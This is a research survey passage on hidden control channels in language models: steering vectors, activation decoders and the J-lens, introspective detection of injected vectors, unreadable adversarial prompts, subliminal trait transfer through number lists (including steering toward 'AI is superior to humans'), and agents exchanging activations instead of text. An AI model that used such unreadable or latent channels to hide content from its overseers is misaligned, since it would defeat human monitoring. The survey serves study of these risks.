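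Conciseness and Spanish both began as written instructions, so each had a correct description. The literary style came from a steering vector that moves Gemma from its usual assistant manner towards that of a dramatic narrator, and the descriptions of it were less precise. The model named the novelist J.G. Ballard, but also suggested "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator" and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which seems to be made up. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a summary of the same work, acknowledges that no single description captures the behavior.

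The framed soft prompt also reproduced less of this style than the prepended one. Perhaps the frame excludes whatever part of the style is hard to express as an instruction. But the difference was ten points on one target, and another training run might give a different result.

### Decoders for activations

Steering vectors change activations directly, so putting them into words requires a way to read activations. InSPEcT pastes activations into another run of the same model, which can be unreliable because the model was never trained to take activations from a different layer as input. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) dealt with this by training a copy of the model to answer questions about activations.

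Suppose a model has a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and a user asks what color the sky is. The software records the activations in layer 15 at the user's question and inserts them at the start of the copy, followed by the words "How will the assistant speak?". Training teaches the copy to answer "Like a pirate". The user's question does not mention pirates, but its tokens attend to the hidden instruction, so their activations retain a trace of it. In part of the training data, the researchers left out the activations at the instruction itself, because the copy could otherwise read off the instruction's words.

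Pan and colleagues trained the decoder on 16,732 such examples about goals, personas and facts. It was then 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying hidden instructions, although GPT-4 could see both the user's message and the model's reply. The method also works in reverse. A user can write a question and the desired answer, and backpropagation through the decoder shows how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely. In practice, they used this signal to change the model's weights.

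According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), later researchers trained similar decoders on a larger mix of tasks, called them activation oracles and tested them on inputs far from their training data. Since an oracle is a language model, it can give a fluent answer whether or not the activation supports it. Its stated confidence is little help, because the direction in its activations that governs stated confidence is almost unrelated to the one that tracks correctness. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) explored oracles that read several layers, and estimated uncertainty by checking whether several sampled answers agreed. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation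 and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, it consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Its score is the fraction of variance explained, which in its usual form is

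$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the recovered activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means that the text preserved everything, and a score of 0 means that it was no more useful than guessing the average.

This comes close to measuring how much of an activation can pass through language. However, the texts contain verifiably false claims about the model's input, at a rate that does not fall with further training. A false phrase could still help the second model recover the activation, since the objective rewards accurate recovery, not truth. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader would take them to mean. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to differences between activations, and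 a mean-difference vector is an average of such differences.

### The J-lens

A decoder that learns to write descriptions can also learn to make them up. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which calculates from the model itself which words an activation makes more likely.

If someone makes a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the later layers carry the change forward to the final activations at that position and all later ones. For small changes, the effect is nearly linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

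$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The model scores each word $w$ by multiplying the final activation by a vector $u_w$. The J-lens vector for $w$ is

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w,$$

the direction at layer $\ell$ that most raises the model's tendency to produce $w$, then or later. To read an activation, one ranks all the words by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with it.

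A two-dimensional example shows what the Jacobian adds. Let $u_w = (1,0)$, so the word's score depends only on the first coordinate of the final activation. Suppose the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, so a change of $(a,b)$ at layer $\ell$ becomes $(a+2b,\,b)$ at the final layer. Then $v_w = (1,2)$, so the second coordinate at layer $\ell$ affects the word's score twice as much as the first. Comparing the layer-$\ell$ activation directly with $u_w$ would miss this effect, because the second coordinate of $u_w$ is zero.

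Nearest-word decoding also ranks words by a dot product, but it scores them by how closely their embeddings resemble the vector, while the J-lens scores them by how much the vector raises the model's chance of writing them. The J-lens averages over many prompts because a vector may promote a word in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence.

The J-lens can also label a steering vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) labels directions in activation space by listing the highest- and lowest-ranked words for each direction and by approximating it with a combination of a few J-lens vectors. The calculation requires access to the weights but works on many kinds of model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) computes J-lens vectors for 45 open-weight models and finds that a rotation approximately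 maps one model's vectors onto another's.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens reveals words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers. They then swapped the activation's components along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require such an unstated step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

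### How much of an activation is verbalizable

A model has many more J-lens vectors than its activations have coordinates, so some combination of these vectors can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They chose this limit because about 25 vectors are typically active at once. They then split each activation into the closest point in the J-space and a remainder.

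The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The researchers also examined concept vectors, a type of mean-difference vector. To make one for "bread", they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. In a typical concept vector, 6% to 7% of the variance lay in the J-space.

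Yet this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers tried to replace the item with another by swapping their vectors. With J-lens vectors, the new item rose into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. With the J-space part of concept vectors, it did so in 59%, and with the remainder, scaled to the same size, in only 5%. Even this 5% seems to have depended on the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

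The model can do many ordinary tasks without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, Claude now said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly fell, but accuracy on problems with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero when the removal was heaviest.

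These results mean that a short list of words may describe a steering vector badly. The part of a concept vector outside the J-space does little to make a model name the concept, but it could still affect grammar, style or other processes that do not depend on the J-space. For example, the J-space part of a vector for answering in Spanish might contain the word "Spanish", while the rest of the vector produces much of its effect.

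The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete, so the 90% of an activation that it misses is not necessarily inexpressible. A longer phrase, or a sentence from a natural language autoencoder, might capture some of it. The experiments on reporting also show that variance is a poor measure of importance.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The paper argues that the J-space plays a similar role, but takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a more mechanical account, showing that the lens favors directions along which a small change grows strongly and coherently as it passes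 through the model. This explains several of the earlier results without requiring a workspace, though they remain agnostic about whether there is one.

### Can a model report a vector that someone inserts?

The steered model itself might be able to describe a vector while the vector is acting on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested this on Claude models. Lindsey told a model that researchers might have inserted a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and on some trials added a concept vector. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the insertion from its own words.

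Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the vector at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an insertion in 100 trials without a vector. Lindsey also added the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, to check whether they made it more inclined to say yes. The number of yes answers didn't increase.

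In one failed trial, Lindsey added the vector for "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector clearly affected the text, even though the model denied detecting it. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an insertion in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for them showed no discernible pattern, so it may have made them up.

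*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the tests on open-weight models and also found moderate detection rates with no false positives under several wordings of the question. Post-training seems to be necessary for this. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a vector about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterward, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of the vectors at moderate strength. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false positives. The model then named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, fewer than half of those in which it detected a vector.

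The same paper gives further evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and added the difference between their vectors, in one direction and then the other. In 23% of pairs, both directions triggered a report. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both push the model towards it. The paper traces detection to features that respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress a default answer of "No". Identifying the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This is less surprising, since adding a "bread" vector near the output should make the word "bread" more likely.

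A model that detects an inserted vector may therefore be unable to identify its content. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarizes an argument by Lederman and Mahowald that models notice an anomaly but cannot reliably say what it is, and often guess a common word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes tests of this kind with 821 concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that detection can be accurate but questions whether it is introspection, since the model may only be sensitive to irregularities and then report them. It also cites a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of inserted vectors after being fine-tuned to do so. Training can thus create a detector, which may be a useful safeguard against hidden steering, but this result is weak evidence of what models can do without that training.

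In most of these tests, the vector is still present while the model answers, so it can push the answer towards the concept directly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the vector before the model writes anything, so it can affect the answer only through the keys and values it has left in the cache. The paper reports that models can still detect it. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted vectors in the user's message alone. A single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", usually made Claude name the vector's concept when asked about an inserted thought, but did not make Claude mention the concept earlier in its answer.

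### Outside the vocabulary or below language

The vectors in a soft prompt for conciseness match no token in the vocabulary, but what the prompt does can be put into words, since the instruction "Be concise." has almost the same effect. This is true of the framed version and also of the prepended version, which Gemma could not describe. A model's inability to describe a vector is therefore weak evidence that no description exists.

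The steered literary style is harder to translate because it did not begin as an instruction. "Emulate J.G. Ballard." gives a reader some idea of the style, but a useful translation would have to reproduce it when used in a prompt. The substitution test from neologism learning could check this over many requests. A close match would mean that words can express the style, even though the vector itself is outside the vocabulary. A poor match would leave the question open, because the model's own descriptions are only one source of possible translations.

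Whether a vector can be described also depends on who is describing it. Linguists can often state rules of grammar that other people follow but cannot state. Similarly, Claude kept writing Spanish after the exchange had changed what it reported about the language, and an observer can easily describe what it was doing. A steering vector that acted on such a process could be absent from the model's own reports and still have a simple description in English. If that description worked as a prompt, the vector would fail the second working test for a control language, which requires content that text does not carry.

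The same information can also be outside the J-space in one task and inside it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length. When Claude continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right point, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke lines. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions in the passage, and Claude answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

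## Do text prompts that people cannot read form a language of their own?

Some strings of ordinary tokens look like gibberish to people but reliably control a language model. They resemble a hidden language more than vectors do, because anyone can write them down and give them to any model that accepts text. In a language, though, the parts of a string keep their meaning from one string to the next, and someone who knows those meanings can write a new string without searching for it.

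### Searching for an unreadable twin

Gradient descent cannot adjust a token by a small step because tokens are discrete. Searches for text prompts therefore use gradients only to choose which replacements to try. The software starts with a string and a score for how well it works. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate which other tokens would improve the score. It then tries a batch of strings that each differ from the current one by a single token, keeps the best and repeats the process. This procedure does not favor grammatical text.

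Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used such a search to replace readable prompts. They took a prompt $p^*$, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil.", had a model write 100 answers to it, and looked for another prompt $p$ that made the same answers as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence

$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big],$$

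where $P(d \mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $d$ after the prompt $p$.

For the soil prompt, the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer is about 40 times less probable after this string than after the original prompt. That is a small difference for a whole answer, because it builds up over every token. GPT-4 read the same 100 answers and guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This readable question had a divergence of 19.4, which by the same calculation makes a typical answer more than 200 million times less probable than after the original.

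Across 100 prompts for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only about half the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. This is poor evidence that gibberish is a better medium than English. The search fitted each string to the answers, while GPT-4 made a single guess and, in the soil example, left out the word "two". The original prompt is also readable, and its divergence is always zero.

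Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 strings found on Vicuna-7B to 13 other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original prompt. It gave the top rating to 71 responses from Vicuna-7B, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, the only model below 50. Within Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, strings found on large models worked well on small ones, but strings found on small models worked less well on large ones.

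These ratings are a much looser test than the divergence. A model that recognizes "aerate soil" and "ways" can give a good answer while ignoring the rest (though "két" is also meaningful, as Hungarian for "two"). The transfer test did not include strings with the same recognizable words and random tokens in between, which would have been a useful comparison.

Still, the unreadable tokens affect the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the distribution of answers generally changed more for the unreadable strings than for the readable prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) analyzes machine-made prompts for six models and describes several kinds of token in them. The last token is often intelligible and has a strong effect. Of the others, some can be removed without loss, some are fillers that unrelated tokens can replace, and the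 rest are keywords loosely related to the output. The two findings may be compatible, because a token can affect the exact probabilities of many answers without affecting their gist.

### How much do the surviving keywords explain?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from unreadable text. Their search for such text starts with a sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then changes tokens to make it as easy as possible for the models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to reconstruct the original sentence.

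The researchers used the resulting strings as background for questions in plain English. One set of 100 contexts states facts about invented people and companies, so a model cannot answer from memory. The other set is 100 easy school math problems, which require a model to work out how several numbers are related. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

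| Form of the context | Invented facts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with inserted characters | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string from the search | 80% | 54% |

With the unreadable strings, the models recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics problems. But with the shuffled words that the search starts from, they already recovered about 55% and 30%. Surviving keywords in no particular order therefore account for about two-thirds of the recovered accuracy on the invented facts and half on the mathematics problems.

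The search adds the rest. It might restore some of the word order, mark which words belong together or add tokens with a meaning of their own. Only the last would suggest a new vocabulary. One of the original sentences is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unreadable version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly" and, in full, contains all three numbers and nearly all of the original words.

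As a further check, the researchers kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens, in their original order. Four models solved 12% to 25% of the mathematics problems from these shortened versions, compared with 41% to 75% from the unreadable strings. The lower scores are weak evidence that keywords are not enough, because the shortened versions can lack information needed to solve the problem. The sentence about Carly, for example, has lost the number 14, and nobody could count the arms without it.

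A better test is to forbid the original words. Duan and colleagues tried this and report much worse performance. They attribute the drop to weak search methods, which may be right, but so far their strings work mainly as damaged English. Their analysis of Llama 3 8B also supports this interpretation. Deleting a token that came from the original sentence usually changed the model's final activation more than deleting an added one. The model's activations for the unreadable context also moved closer to those for the original sentence once it had processed the question, so the question seems to help the model infer how the keywords fit together.

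Another of their experiments is harder to explain by keywords alone. Models trained on unreadable mathematics problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. The strings must therefore share some regularity that models can learn. It could be a convention for encoding meaning, or noise that the search tends to produce and a model can learn to ignore.

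### Prompts that did not start as sentences

Other searches start from a task instead of an English prompt. AutoPrompt, an algorithm from 2020, searches for a few tokens that make a model complete facts correctly. The string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", placed after a place name, gets Meta's OPT-1.3b to output the right continent more often than "belongs to the continent of" does. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared such prompts with human-written ones on two OPT models. Across 24 kinds of fact, the larger model answered correctly 46% of the time with AutoPrompt's strings, 29% with human prompts and 58% with soft prompts.

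The researchers also recorded which MLP units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the units activated by two prompts of the same type overlapped by 33 to 66. For two prompts of different types, the overlap was only 13 to 26, even when both were meant to retrieve the same kind of fact. The units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, including function words and inflected verbs. Many of those typical of AutoPrompt's strings responded to programming terms, numbers and unusual symbols. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models developed a separate pathway for unnatural input as a side effect of training.

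If models processed these strings as they process English, the overlap should have been higher, so the result counts against treating all unreadable prompts as damaged English. But it is weak evidence for a second language. Only four units in each model passed the filter for being typical of AutoPrompt's strings, although looser filters gave similar results. In the larger model, these units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap with human prompts tended to be higher. Kervadec and colleagues note this trend but tested only two sizes, both far smaller than most of the models in Duan and colleagues' study. Even a separate pathway for these strings would not show that they form a language, because such a pathway can process input that has no vocabulary or grammar.

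A shared language should also work across models, but AutoPrompt's strings do so unevenly. In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested the strings on 15 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Strings found on the smaller of two BERT models, an early Google family, scored 50% on that model, 47% on the larger one and 5% on the smallest GPT-2. They averaged 26.9% across all 15 models, the same score a program would get by always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. Human-written prompts did worse, averaging 22.0%.

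Transfer improved when BERT and T5 were combined, with one model proposing candidate tokens and the other choosing among them. The average rose to 29.5%, and T5 did better with the joint strings than with those found on T5 alone. Combining T5 with GPT-2 made transfer worse than using either model alone. Transfer was much better in Melamed and colleagues' experiment, probably because their strings often contained pieces of the request, the models were mostly newer chat models that can guess what a garbled request means, and a good answer didn't have to contain one exact word.

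### Looking for a vocabulary or a grammar

None of these studies reports a dictionary or a set of rules for writing a new unreadable prompt without a search. The regularities they do find mostly involve similarity to human language. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's strings tended to work better on the model that produced them when their meaning was closer to that of the human prompts (a correlation above 0.9). Real English words made up 86% of the strings from the successful pair of models, against 82% of BERT's own. However, another pair produced strings with 89% real words that transferred hardly better than BERT's.

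Token order matters in many of the strings, but not consistently. Shuffling the tokens of BERT's strings cut their accuracy to less than a quarter. In Melamed and colleagues' tests, shuffling disrupted the unreadable strings less than the readable prompts in Pythia, more in Mistral and about equally in Vicuna. A grammar would require rules that hold from one string to another, and sensitivity to order alone does not show that such rules exist. *Evil twins are not that evil* found no well-formed syntactic relations between the keywords and the output.

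Duan and colleagues present a syntax tree for one of their strings. They trained a small add-on to a Llama model to extract the grammatical structure of English sentences, then applied it to the string. Part of the tree makes sense as a garbled version of the original sentence. But an add-on trained to draw English trees will draw one for any input, and one example cannot show how often the tree is meaningful.

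Daras and Dimakis reported in 2022 that the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made OpenAI's DALL-E 2 draw birds, as Melamed and colleagues recount. Millière pointed out that the phrase resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, and that the model splits words into fragments. The phrase may have worked because it contained pieces of real names, rather than because it was a hidden word.

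### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Text can also carry a signal that has no visible connection to its words. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A student model is trained on these lists, which never mention cats, and sometimes comes to name the cat as its favorite animal. Training changes the student's weights, so this is not a control channel in the strict sense, but it is the best evidence that meaningless-looking text can carry specific content.

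In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with a mean-difference vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction. This shift makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. Training a copy of the same model to predict these numbers pushes the copy's activations in the same direction, so the copy also comes to favor cats.

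The researchers tested this by removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, which prevented nearly all of the effect. Steering a teacher with the vector, without any instruction, also passed the preference on. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but perhaps not all of it. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not steer the original model did not pass to students. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that an image generator drew the student's preferred animal more often when it used the student to process its prompts. A constant shift accounted for much of this effect too.

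Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, steer the teacher model with a vector instead of an instruction. They train the vector to make a model produce a chosen word or sentence, add it to the teacher's activations while the teacher writes lists of three-digit numbers, and train a student on 10,000 of these lists. Across four models and nine animals, this passed on preferences more reliably than instructions did. It also raised the probability of whole sentences, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the students still rarely produced them. Blank and colleagues had found that subliminal learning needs a particular kind of optimizer and training restricted to a small set of added weights, but vector steering works without either condition.

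Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the vector that had shaped the number lists. They froze the original model and, without access to that vector, trained a single new one to make the lists more probable. For the animals, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from 0.45 to 0.86, compared with near zero for ordinary number lists. For "AI is superior to humans", it reached 0.97 in a Qwen model, and adding the recovered vector made the model write "AI is superior to humans in all aspects". For a sentence about the hopelessness of everything, the similarity in the same model was only 0.16.

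Lists of numbers can thus carry a complete sentence, but only under favorable conditions. The reader needs thousands of lists and must know that the sender added one fixed vector across neighboring layers. In preliminary experiments, the method failed on lists from teachers that had received an instruction. Most importantly, the teacher and student were always copies of the same model.

### Do the numbers mean anything to a different model?

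If the vector explanation is right, a different model should learn little from the lists, because the same shift in preference would affect its choice of numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vectors for several traits, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

Training experiments mostly agree. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named it in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single training run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters. A Qwen student improved markedly after training on answers from a model that counted better, while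 a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

The dependence on a shared model is therefore strong but not absolute. It weakens when the student receives more than the text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between different small models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which the finished lists do not include. The dependence also weakens when the teacher writes ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one earlier study that found traits pass between model families through natural language, and another that found they do so more readily than through numbers. Prose can contain faint associations that many models share, even after every open reference to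 the trait is removed. Number lists contain few such associations, so what they carry depends much more on the particular model that wrote them.

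## How do language models pass activations to one another?

Several language models can share a task, with one planning, another criticizing the plan and a third writing the answer. They usually exchange text. A model could instead send activation vectors it has already computed, which would save the time spent generating text and might give the receiver more information.

### What text costs

Communicating through text is slow because a model writes one token at a time. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, measured the delay with two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. The sender wrote about 80 tokens of analysis, which the receiver read before answering. The exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which writing the analysis took 1,312. The receiver alone took 308 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues also point out that many tokens do little for the task and mainly keep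 the text grammatical and coherent.

Text also discards information, because it reduces the probabilities of all next tokens to a single choice. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which LLaMA-2-70B wrote "9" where the correct token was "6". The model had also given "6" some probability, but a reader of the text sees only the "9".

How much information is lost when a model sends text instead of activations depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver is a copy of the sender and gets the sender's whole prompt along with its text, it can recompute every activation. Sending the activations then saves computation but adds no information. It can add information if the sender has processed input that the receiver has not, if the two models differ, or if the sender did not write out its intermediate steps as tokens.

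### Sending an average of several words

CIPHER, the method of Pham and colleagues, stays close to text. At each step, the sender computes a probability $p_w$ for every token $w$ as usual. The software then skips the choice of a token and produces the average of all token embeddings $e_w$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\bar e = \sum_w p_w\, e_w.$$

Suppose the sender gives "nine" a probability of 0.6 and "six" a probability of 0.4, and the embeddings of these words are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. CIPHER sends $0.6\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) = (0.6, 0.4)$, which preserves both options and their weights, whereas text would send only one of the two embeddings. The sender uses this vector as its own next input and continues until the token nearest to its latest vector is the end-of-message token. The finished sequence then enters the receiver's input in place of the message's text.

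CIPHER needs no training, but both models must have the same vocabulary. Their embeddings may differ. When LLaMA-65B sends a message to LLaMA2-70B, for example, CIPHER weights the receiver's embeddings by the sender's probabilities.

The researchers tested CIPHER in debates, in which two models answer a question, then revise their answers twice after receiving each other's. With two copies of LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER reached 66.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 64.8% for a debate in text and 60.0% for a single answer. On arithmetic expressions, the scores were 85.0%, 81.1% and 79.5%, in the same order. Across five datasets and several models, CIPHER beat text debate by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. These gains are small. Three of the datasets had 200 test questions each, so one percentage point equals two questions. CIPHER also saves no generation steps, because it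 sends one vector for each token that text would use.

A further experiment supports the explanation that CIPHER helps by preserving alternatives. Accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER when the sender used averages only where it was uncertain and ordinary tokens elsewhere, but fell sharply when it used averages only where it was confident.

### Overwriting one activation

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, use a single vector as the whole message. The sender and receiver each process their own prompt up to layer 26. The software then replaces the receiver's last-token activation with the sender's, and the receiver continues from there. Adding or averaging the two activations worked less well.

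In the clearest test, the sender model is given the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver model has to identify the country Alice is in. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the receiver was right 2% of the time without a message, 77% with a text message and 83% with the sender's activation. A single model given both prompts scored 86%. Since the receiver was almost never right without a message, the activation must have carried information about the place.

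The researchers then gave both models the same question, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the sender and the 8-billion-parameter one as the receiver, and tested 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Passing the activation worked better than a text debate on five datasets and equally well on one. On GSM8K it did much worse, scoring 64% against 75%. The paper's headline gain of up to 27% over text is relative. It matches the result on formal logic, where the text debate scored 37%, passing the activation scored 47%, and the receiver alone scored 42%.

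The sender's activation has 3,072 coordinates and the receiver's has 4,096, so the software overwrites the last 3,072 of the receiver's and leaves the first 1,024 unchanged. Matching coordinates need not play the same role in both models. Ramesh and Li also trained a linear map between the two activation spaces on ordinary sentences. Using the map raised the score on four datasets and lowered it on three.

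Some of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge. On questions about professional law, the smaller model alone scored 0% and the larger one 20%, both below the 25% expected from random choice among four options. Answers counted only if they matched the correct one exactly, so many may have been in the wrong form. An inserted vector could raise such scores just by changing how the receiver phrases its answer, a problem that the game about Alice does not have.

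Ramesh and Li estimate that sending activations takes less than a quarter of the compute of sending text, because the sender makes only part of one pass through its layers instead of a full pass for every token it writes. But they calculate this as if the model reprocessed the whole prompt on each pass. A KV cache makes that unnecessary, so the saving would usually be smaller in practice.

### Placing hidden states in the input

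A longer message can consist of one hidden state for each token that the sender writes. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that works this way. The sender writes a plan, and the software records the last layer's activation just before each token. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these activations, and the software places the results between two marker tokens in the receiver's input.

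The researchers train the receiver's weights along with the adapter, so the receiver learns to read this kind of message. Because it would at first learn very little from hidden states alone, they replace a varying share of each message with the ordinary embeddings of the plan's tokens. They also reward the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. Without the adapter, success fell from 70.5% to 4.1%.

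The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the receiver, completed within 20 steps.

| What the receiver gets | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the plan | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Written plan, after training on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| No plan, after training without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 |
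| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 |

Hidden states outperform written plans by 3.4 points on seen tasks but only 0.5 on unseen ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 and 0.1 points, while with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model it is 3.3 and 6.7. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written plans did better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), and hidden states led only on the hardest level, by less than a point. The low score with messages from a different task suggests that the receiver uses the messages' content, though the researchers had trained it to respond to this difference.

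Interlat also worked with a Qwen sender and a Llama receiver, after the researchers trained the receiver on the Qwen model's messages. The receiver then completed 71.0% of seen tasks and 71.4% of unseen ones, slightly more than it did with messages from a Llama sender.

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires no training, but the sender and receiver must be copies of the same model. The sender writes a message, and the software keeps the last layer's activations for the message's final 64 tokens. It also looks up the ordinary embeddings of these tokens. The activations and embeddings represent the same text but lie in different regions of the space, so the software moves the activations towards the embeddings in several steps.

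1. It subtracts each set's average, so that both are centered on zero.
2. It rescales each set so that the points spread out equally in every direction in which they vary. This is called whitening.
3. It finds the rotation that best carries the whitened activations $S_w$ onto the whitened embeddings $R_w$:

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert S_w Q - R_w \rVert^2.$$

4. It restores the original scale and average of the embeddings.
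5. It gives every vector the average length of a token embedding. Last-layer activations in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as long as embeddings, and such long vectors would attract too much attention.
6. It moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest token's embedding.

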